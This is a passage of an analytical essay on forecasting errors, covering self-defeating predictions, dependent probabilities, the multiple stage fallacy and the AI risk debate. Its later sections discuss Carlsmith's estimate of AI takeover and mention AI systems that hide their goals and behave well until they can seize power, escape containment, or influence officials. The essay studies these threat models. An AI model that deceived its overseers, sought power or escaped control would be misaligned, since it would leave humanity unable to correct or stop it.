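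Reactions can also make a forecast come true. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and its readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers are assumed to react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, so accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10%.

The essay on self-defeating predictions recommends conditional forecasts. The inspector under the 30% law can say that the risk is 40% without repairs and 10% with them, and both statements stay true whatever the owners do. The owners also learn how much the repairs would reduce the risk. Schubert's point about motives explains why forecasters may resist this advice. According to the essay, climate scientists worry that a forecast that includes society's countermeasures would reduce the alarm that prompts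 those measures.

### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. In the late 1990s some people predicted failures in banking, power and transport. Governments and companies responded by repairing their systems, and the Commerce Department estimated that this cost about 100 billion dollars in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

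If the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster, the forecast of disaster is a clear example of a self-defeating forecast. But the New Year would also have been quiet if the danger had been small all along. To tell which explanation is right, we need to look at computers that nobody had repaired. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy, had hardly more trouble than those that spent heavily. The same was true of small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare. He concluded that much of the work was unnecessary and that organizations could have fixed many faults as they appeared.

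Defenders of the work reply that the comparison is unfair. Some of the countries that spent little depended less on computers, and late starters could use software that manufacturers had already corrected and methods that others had paid to develop. Some faults also did harm. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

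The fault was real and some systems needed repair, but the comparison with late starters is good evidence that the most alarming forecasts would have failed even with far less work. To that extent, the case is poor support for sleepwalk bias. Those forecasters were wrong about the computers because they lacked domain knowledge, and they would have been wrong even if they had predicted everybody's reaction correctly.

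### The Ehrlich–Simon wager

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

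Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices reward people for finding new deposits, using less and switching to substitutes. Some of this happened. Drink companies replaced tin with aluminium in cans, and telephone companies replaced copper wires with glass fibre. Ehrlich underestimated this reaction, but his forecast was not self-defeating in the strict sense, because people could react to prices without reading it.

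But ten years of prices for five metals is a small sample. A deep recession in the early 1980s reduced demand, and the price of tin collapsed in 1985 when a group of governments ran out of money to support it. Neither event was a response to scarcity. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated in 2011 that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 until then. Simon's defenders answer that metal prices have fallen over much longer periods.

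Simon was right that people respond to scarcity, but their response doesn't guarantee lower prices within any particular decade. Cheap copper also doesn't mean that people will respond to harms that have no price. For example, a mining company that pollutes a river may never have to pay for the damage.

### Voluntary distancing during Covid-19

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not spontaneously change their behaviour. They called this scenario unlikely. People who later cited the figures as a failed prediction were treating a warning about that scenario as a forecast of what would actually happen.

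In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson measured how much people changed their behaviour without being ordered to. They used mobile phone records to count visits to more than 2 million American businesses. To separate the effect of the law from that of fear, they compared businesses in the same local area on either side of a boundary where only one government had ordered people to stay at home. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of them. The fall began before the orders and was closely related to the number of deaths reported in the county. Customers who still went out moved from busy shops to quieter ones.

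The 7 points measure how much an order added in the place where it applied, once people were already afraid. An order might also have frightened people in the next county, which the comparison would miss. Even so, a forecaster who assumed people would behave normally until the government forbade it would have been badly wrong about that spring.

More than a million Americans still died of Covid-19 in the following years, despite people's caution and the vaccines. Caution that depends on reported deaths fades when deaths fall, so people go back to restaurants and the virus spreads again. This kind of reaction reduces the worst figures but does not bring the harm close to zero.

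### Gloor's incongruent forecasts

Lukas Gloor writes in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024) that he made this mistake about Covid-19. He had not foreseen how much people would voluntarily avoid infection, so he overpredicted the difference between countries with and without lockdowns. He notes that lockdowns saved fewer lives than he would naively have predicted, but also cost the economy less, since many customers would have stayed at home anyway.

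Gloor calls such a forecast "incongruent". The forecaster gets a narrow measure right, such as the growth in infections, but overlooks how that growth changes the world. The forecast then describes an inconsistent world in which the hospitals are full and everyone knows someone who has the virus, but people still eat out as usual.

Gloor finds the same fault in forecasts about AI. Some people who had followed the field for years expected rapid progress but did not expect the public to notice. Then OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and many people saw for themselves how capable AI was becoming. Gloor thinks this made it much easier to ask governments for significant policies against the risks. His other example is early deployment. Older discussions of AI risk dealt at length with whether a very capable system could escape from a sealed computer and reach the internet. Instead,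 companies connected their systems to the internet themselves to make money, long before the systems were that capable.

These two reactions have opposite effects on the risk. Public alarm may lead to precautions, but early deployment removed a precaution people had taken for granted. Someone who checks her forecast for incongruence will find responses she had missed, but she must still work out whether they increase or reduce the risk.

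Gloor also wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had described the path to wide deployment beforehand. A commenter replied that something like it had always been one of his default scenarios, and cited a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* had argued that an AI restricted to answering questions would not stay restricted for long, because its owners would profit from letting it act. Its example was automated share trading, where a firm that waits for a human to approve each trade loses to faster competitors. The commenter conceded that the paper had missed some details, such as the habit of releasing new models widely by default. Another reader had bought a book containing a later version of the argument but had not reached that chapter.

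The reply weakens Gloor's claim that nobody saw deployment coming, but it supports his larger claim that forecasters could have seen it. Gloor acknowledges that hindsight may make both developments look more obvious than they were. He thinks it would be unfair to expect anyone to have described a ChatGPT moment before OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In his view, people could have foreseen it as a possibility sometime between that release and the release of GPT-3, its successor, a year later.

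### Disasters that came despite warnings

Readers of Schubert's essay soon offered counterexamples. In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders took reckless risks because they believed the authorities had learned how to prevent a crash. Other readers mentioned overfishing and climate change, where the harm has continued despite years of warnings.

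Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk. He had claimed that people predict sleepwalking more often than it happens. To test that claim, we have to know both what people predicted and what happened.

| | People did enough | People did too little |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster expected too little | Sleepwalk bias | Correct prediction of disaster |
| Forecaster expected enough | Correct reassurance | False reassurance |

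Schubert's examples all come from the top left of this table. Overfishing belongs in the top right if the people who warned about it also expected to be ignored. The traders of 2007 belong in the bottom right because the reaction they counted on was not enough. Adding more examples from one cell cannot establish which error is more common. One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of predictions and warnings, but thought it would be hard.

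The examples people remember are also a skewed sample, because failed predictions of doom make better stories than correct forecasts of routine repairs. This selection is most serious for threats to everyone. If a nuclear war had killed all of humanity in 1962, nobody would be compiling lists of averted disasters, so the author of every such list has survived, however lucky that survival was. One reader raised a similar objection to Adams's use of the Cold War. The reader argued that people had hardly foreseen a disaster and found a way to avoid it, since the Soviet Union fell apart after several close calls, to nearly everyone's surprise.

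The record therefore supports Schubert's first cause better than it supports his estimate of the average error. Forecasters do leave out reactions, sometimes very large ones, but it is still unknown how often this makes them too pessimistic, or by how much.

### When people are likely to react

In response to the counterexamples, Schubert added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than other concerns. Conflict or free-riding, where each party hopes that others will act, may prevent cooperation. The problem may also be technically harder than people first thought.

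| | Visible danger? | Time? | Means? | Incentive to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Yes, with a known date | Years | Known repairs | Strong: firms would bear much of the loss |
| Covid-19, spring 2020 | Yes, once local deaths rose | Weeks | Staying at home, if one's job allowed it | Strong for one's own health, weaker for strangers' |
| Outbreak of war, 1914 | Yes | Just over a month | Negotiation | Weak: each government feared giving way |
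| Financial crisis, 2008 | Poorly | Years, for those who saw it | Safer lending and more capital | Weak: risky lending was profitable |
| Climate change | Yes, but gradual | Decades | Partly available | Weak: each country gains from others' cuts |

These entries are judgements made with hindsight, whereas a forecaster has to make them beforehand. They are still more useful than applying the same discount for human ingenuity to every forecast. Schubert suspects that people vary their expectations too little from case to case, predicting too much sleepwalking where a reaction is likely and too little where it isn't.

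The people who see the danger also need the power to act on it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* flew in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching, because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA still had hours to postpone the launch until a warmer day. But managers under pressure to keep to the schedule overruled the engineers, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died. NASA then stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years while engineers redesigned the booster joint.

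## How linked steps change the probability of a disaster

The *Challenger* disaster needed a cold morning, a seal that failed in the cold, and managers who overruled their engineers. A forecaster who has estimated the chance of each step still has to combine the estimates, and the chain rule tells her how. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

"P(B given A)" is the probability of B if A has happened. A forecaster can multiply the plain probabilities P(A), P(B) and P(C) instead of conditional ones if the steps are independent, meaning that learning that some of them happened would not change the probability of the others. If the steps are dependent, multiplying the plain probabilities can give a result that is wrong by a large factor.

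Suppose a chemical tank has an alarm and a shut-off valve, and it bursts only if both fail in an emergency. Each fails in 10% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of emergencies.

But one technician services both devices, and in 5% of emergencies she has skipped the last service. Each device then fails 80% of the time, compared with 6.3% when she has done her job. The failure rate of either device on its own is still

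0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.063 = 0.10,

while the chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.063² = 0.036.

The tank is therefore 3.6 times as likely to burst as simple multiplication implies. The chain rule gives the same answer. If the alarm has failed, the chance that the technician skipped the service rises from 5% to 40%, which raises the valve's chance of failing from 10% to 36%. The chance that both fail is then 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036. Testing each device separately would not reveal the problem, because each one fails as often as its specification allows. Adding a third device with the same failure rate and the same technician would lower the risk only to 2.6%, while an engineer who assumed independence would expect 0.1%.

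Five independent systems that each failed 10% of the time would all fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists such shared causes among the things experts overlook when they assess risks.

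### Failures that prompt repairs

Dependence can also make a disaster less likely. Suppose the alarm fails during a small leak in spring and nobody needs the valve until summer. If the owner always notices the failure and overhauls the valve, reducing the valve's chance of failure to 2%, the probability that both devices fail is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%, a fifth of what it would be if the failures were independent.

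If he notices three times out of four, the valve's chance of failing after the alarm has failed is

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.105,

so both fail about 1% of the time. The engineer who assumed independence would get the right answer by luck, because the shared technician and the owner's repairs happen to cancel.

Even a safeguard that works can change how people behave. Slovic and colleagues cite research on dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises.

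### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the chain rule in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

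| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
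| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He called the original numbers unstable because low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

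The 65% for premise 4 is its probability given the earlier premises. If we treat each premise as impossible without the ones before it, the unconditional probability of premise 4 is 14%. Multiplying six unconditional probabilities of this kind would count the doubt about premise 1 six times, the doubt about premise 2 five times, and so on, and would give about 0.003%.

Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own figure for premise 1. A reader who is certain of premise 1 and keeps the other figures the same gets an overall probability of 7.9%. But the other figures may depend on premise 1. If APS systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make them safe, so the figure for premise 3 should probably go up as well.

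The estimate also accounts for people correcting problems. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would alert people to the danger, so premise 4 can be true only if people respond to them inadequately. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But he also listed ways correction could fail. AI might advance too quickly for people to learn from mistakes. Companies that paid for safer systems might lose to competitors that didn't. A system with long-term goals might behave well until it could seize power with little risk, so people would see no early failure.

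Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputed this part of the estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares expected people to squander any warning. He argued that if governments could not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, they would hardly restrain an industry with huge profits at stake. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he cited the reactions to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as evidence against Soares's view. He thought research bans and intense international cooperation would follow if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

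Soares agreed that a disaster of that kind might change minds but doubted it would happen. The system would have to be capable enough to kill millions but not everyone, and he thought that range was narrow. So they disagree about both whether there will be a visible first failure and what people would do after it. In the tank example, the same two uncertainties accounted for the difference between 0.2% and 3.6%.

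### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method, because he thought it committed an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had named the "multiple stage fallacy". Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was at most 2%. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, compared with 75% in prediction markets, where people bet on events.

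Yudkowsky's first complaint is that forecasters fail to condition the probability of each stage on success in the earlier ones. Whatever carried Trump through four stages, such as an appeal to voters that Silver had underestimated, would probably help him in the last two. Even people who know the chain rule tend to adjust their estimates too little when they only imagine that the early stages have succeeded.

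People also avoid giving any step a probability near 100%, so listing more steps lowers the combined probability. A forecaster who gives every step 80% gets 51% from three steps and 26% from six, and a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add steps. People also forget other routes to the same outcome, some of which skip a step on the list.

Silver's 50% for the late stages should have been higher, because Trump could reach them only by passing the early ones. His 2% may still have been reasonable in August 2015, since improbable things sometimes happen.

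Soares applied the argument to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain gives each step about 50%, which produces 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

Carlsmith could reply that he stated each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and that his report discusses these biases. He also recast the argument as three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is a weak check because he deliberately made the versions consistent.

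Soares proposed a different test, which was to treat survival, too, as an outcome that requires several conditions to hold together. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to sound uncertain could give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that humanity might survive even if one of these conditions failed, which is Yudkowsky's point about forgotten routes applied to survival instead of catastrophe.

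Carlsmith thought that multiplying probabilities is right when a prediction needs every step, such as a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. For other arguments, he recommended looking for whatever links the premises and adding it as a separate premise. The links he suggested included the speed of AI progress and the general competence of institutions. But he saw no strong link between how hard it is to make AI safe and either how soon AI arrives or how well society responds.

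The effect of failing to condition is limited, because the chance that several things all happen is never greater than the chance of the least likely one. Even if Carlsmith's six figures were really unconditional probabilities, and the premises were as tightly linked as possible, the chance that all six are true could not exceed the lowest figure, 40%. Soares put the combined probability at 77% using the three-premise version, with 85%, 95% and 95%, and at 69% using all six, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by only 8 points. Most of the gap between him and Carlsmith must therefore come from disagreement about AI, as Soares said, and not from the arithmetic.

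The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called his use of it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered that his estimates had been conditional. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, covered only worlds in which society had not collapsed. He granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough. But businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of such steps to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total.

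Kaufman gave no figures for that comparison. A business can also check its estimate for each step against thousands of customers, which nobody can do for cryonics or an AI catastrophe. Still, a direct guess at the overall probability depends on the same steps, even if nobody writes them down. Yudkowsky advised people never to use the method. That goes too far, because none of the three problems is a fault in the chain rule itself.

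### Disasters with many routes

The arithmetic is different when any one of several routes is enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of the first route, and so on. Every added route raises the total, just as every added step lowers it in a chain.

The essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that sceptics often treat a goal that can be reached in many ways as if it required particular steps. They find a flaw in one design and conclude that nobody will reach the goal. Critics could have correctly told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce the flight of birds, but people also fly in balloons, helicopters and jets. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of making material for an atomic bomb, because only one had to work. The essay accepts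 an argument based on a single failed step if the laws of physics rule out every alternative, or if all known designs depend on the same difficult step.

The same reasoning applies to dangers. Carlsmith described his 5% as a lower bound, because AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

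*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the opposite error. Someone who lists many routes to a disaster can inflate the total probability, because people are as reluctant to assign very small probabilities as very large ones. Suppose a report lists ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of about 5%. If the report's author thinks 0.5% sounds overconfident and writes 5% for each route, the total becomes 40%.

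Ignoring dependence makes this worse. Suppose each of the ten routes has a 5% chance of succeeding, but all of them require the same invention, which has a 20% chance of existing. The chance that at least one route succeeds then cannot exceed 20%, however long the list. A shared cause raises the chance that every safeguard fails and lowers the chance that at least one of many routes succeeds, so forecasters who assume independence will tend to underestimate the first risk and overestimate the second.

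### The fault tree experiment

How people divide up a problem also affects which causes they think of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this using a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. Their tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

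The participants imagined 100 occasions on which a car failed to start and divided them among the diagram's branches. Of the laypeople, 93 saw the full diagram, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full diagram, and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

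Deleting a branch from a diagram doesn't change how often cars fail for the reasons on that branch. People who saw a shortened diagram should therefore have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". The table shows how much they moved. The last column divides the actual increase in that category by the increase needed for consistency.

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full diagram | "Other", shortened diagram | "Other" if consistent | Share of required increase |
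|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Laypeople: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

People mostly blamed the causes they could still see instead of attributing more failures to the last category. Laypeople attributed 26% of failures to the battery when they saw the full diagram and 43% when the diagram left out starting, ignition and mischief. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

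Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since with the same branches missing, the mechanics made 41% of the required increase and the laypeople made only 16%. But there were few mechanics, and after 15 years of repairing cars they still missed more than half of the required increase. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people with more domain knowledge were less biased but did not adjust completely.

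Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, compared possible explanations and found that the main one was availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause missing from the diagram comes to mind less easily. The experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy, because it compares estimates with those of people who saw the full diagram, and those people may also have been wrong about cars.

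Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. An author can therefore make a disaster seem more likely by dividing one route into several, or less likely by leaving routes out. Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his premises is an "all other problems" category. The mechanics' results suggest that even an expert may make that category too small, but they don't show how large it should be for AI.

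## What each side of the AI risk debate holds fixed

People who argue about AI risk often assume, without noticing, that something will stay fixed. Someone who expects little danger may assume that AI systems will go on doing roughly what they do now, while someone who expects disaster may imagine far better systems but assume that governments, companies and voters will carry on as before. People on either side may also project a trend in AI progress forward without asking what keeps it going. Such assumptions can lead people to underestimate the risk as easily as to overestimate it.

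### Judging AI by what it can do now

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues against forecasting from present abilities and revisits earlier forecasts of this kind. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, reasoning that a computer can do only what a programmer can write rules for. Over the next decade, systems that learn from examples took on many tasks for which nobody had written rules.

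The most successful AI systems of the mid-2010s learned to predict things, such as what a photograph showed. Economists began to describe AI as a "prediction machine" and expected it to make predictions cheap. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics. These forecasters expected AI to improve, but only at the things it already did. Later systems could write text and draw pictures.

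Erdil finds the same mistake in an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of work, measured by wages. Companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, a figure from a study of computer vision. They would save 30% of the labour cost on those tasks, and since labour is about half of the total cost, the tasks would become 15% cheaper. The gain in productivity is then

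0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) = 0.008,

or about 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models. He objects to using it for whatever AI will be in ten years.

The objection matters because the inputs would rise together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better systems could affect 40% of work, that half of it was worth automating, and that companies saved 60% of the labour cost. The gain would be

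0.40 × 0.50 × (1/0.70 − 1) = 0.086,

or more than ten times as much, although no single input has grown even threefold.

Erdil would rather start from the human brain, which proves that a system with the brain's resources can do everything people do. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A person has lived roughly a billion seconds by age 30, so growing up takes about 10^24 operations. AI companies already use that many to train a model, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

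Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find that algorithm. AI researchers may have used as many as 10^30 so far. He assumes that the number needed to find one as good is equally likely to be any power of ten between these figures. If the total used grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it will cover 3 of the 15 remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for the model being wrong, then says the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

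Most of that 10% comes from the assumption that the missing ideas are "equally likely" to fall anywhere in that range. Nothing known about brains or chips supports this assumption, and someone who expected the ideas near the far end could accept all of Erdil's facts and estimate almost zero. His historical cases are also all forecasts that proved too low, and someone could make a similar list of people who expected a new ability too soon. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do passably.

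Still, test results since he wrote have supported him more than they have supported anyone who took the AI of early 2025 as a guide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects some of them. On Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Its 2025 models won half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

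The improvement was uneven. The newest models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they solve few complex debugging problems. All these results measure what a system can do in a test, and how soon that changes anything outside the test depends on other people.

### How fast people adopt it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving but their effects to come slowly. They call AI "normal" because they think people should treat it like any other powerful, general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the internet, and not as a new species.

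They divide the path from the laboratory to the world into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk of the same name, illustrates them with programming:

1. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model.
2. A company turns it into a product, such as an editor that writes code.
3. Early adopters learn to use the product, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
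4. Organizations, laws and habits adapt, perhaps to a world in which everybody has software made to measure.

Each stage limits how fast progress can go, and a better method removes only the first of these limits. Electricity in factories is the standard example. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganized the work, which took decades.

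Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including who will commit another crime and who will mistreat a child. Most of these programs relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly for safety, because it is hard to predict how a more complex program will fail. One tool for spotting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop because each round of improvement required driving on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

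If AI does harm only when somebody deploys it, regulators, employers, insurers and users all have chances to intervene. A forecaster who goes straight from a very capable system to a catastrophe leaves these people out. This error resembles sleepwalk bias, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim covers ordinary caution and delay as well as deliberate efforts to avoid disaster.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Its reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor studied some of the most cautious. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot today without asking permission. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using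 AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Not all companies are careful, either. One released an untested update to a popular chatbot, which produced vile abuse, and millions of people kept using the chatbot after a brief withdrawal.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but its count included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

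The gap between that 12% and the 76% shows how much survey results depend on what counts as use. The share of hours spent using AI is harder to inflate than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

More recent business surveys also suggest slow change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that 37% of respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey said AI contributed to their operating profits. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November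 2026, reproduces remarks to a meeting of historians claiming that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

AI companies, by contrast, are hard to describe as slow adopters, even though the figures they report are imperfect measures. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day had risen about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, though that share may have started from almost nothing.

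The surveys don't settle the dispute, because the AI Futures Project's argument doesn't depend on the average firm adopting AI quickly. It depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation and know better than anyone how to use their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with the other account, in which progress comes from constant exchange between research and real-world use.

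The main disagreement is whether a laboratory with very fast internal progress could gain power over the outside world without waiting for the slow stages. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could not, because an AI that improves its own design still faces obstacles outside it. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system would find ways around the obstacles, for example by influencing officials to reduce bureaucratic requirements.

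Both sides hold something fixed. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. The two decades spent developing driverless cars therefore reflect how much data the AI of that period needed, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no reason why future systems should need as much. A reader objected that evolution has already prepared the teenager's brain for steering a body through space, so the hours of practice understate the learning involved. That weakens the example, but it doesn't show that AI is near any limit.

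The AI Futures Project sometimes assumes that enough intelligence can overcome every obstacle. No observation of present systems could be evidence against that assumption, so it needs a separate argument for each obstacle. For example, even if an AI designed a cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still need years to see whether patients lived longer. A government that trusted the AI could waive the trial, but then how quickly the drug became available would depend on the government as well as the AI.

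### What a trend in task length assumes

On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" saw the same curve but thought such growth rates seldom stay stable for long. The AI Futures Project uses the story as a warning against dismissing a danger because it depends on assumptions. The base-raters were right that the growth rate would change, since people soon stopped going out, but wrong to infer that the change would be large enough to prevent a pandemic.

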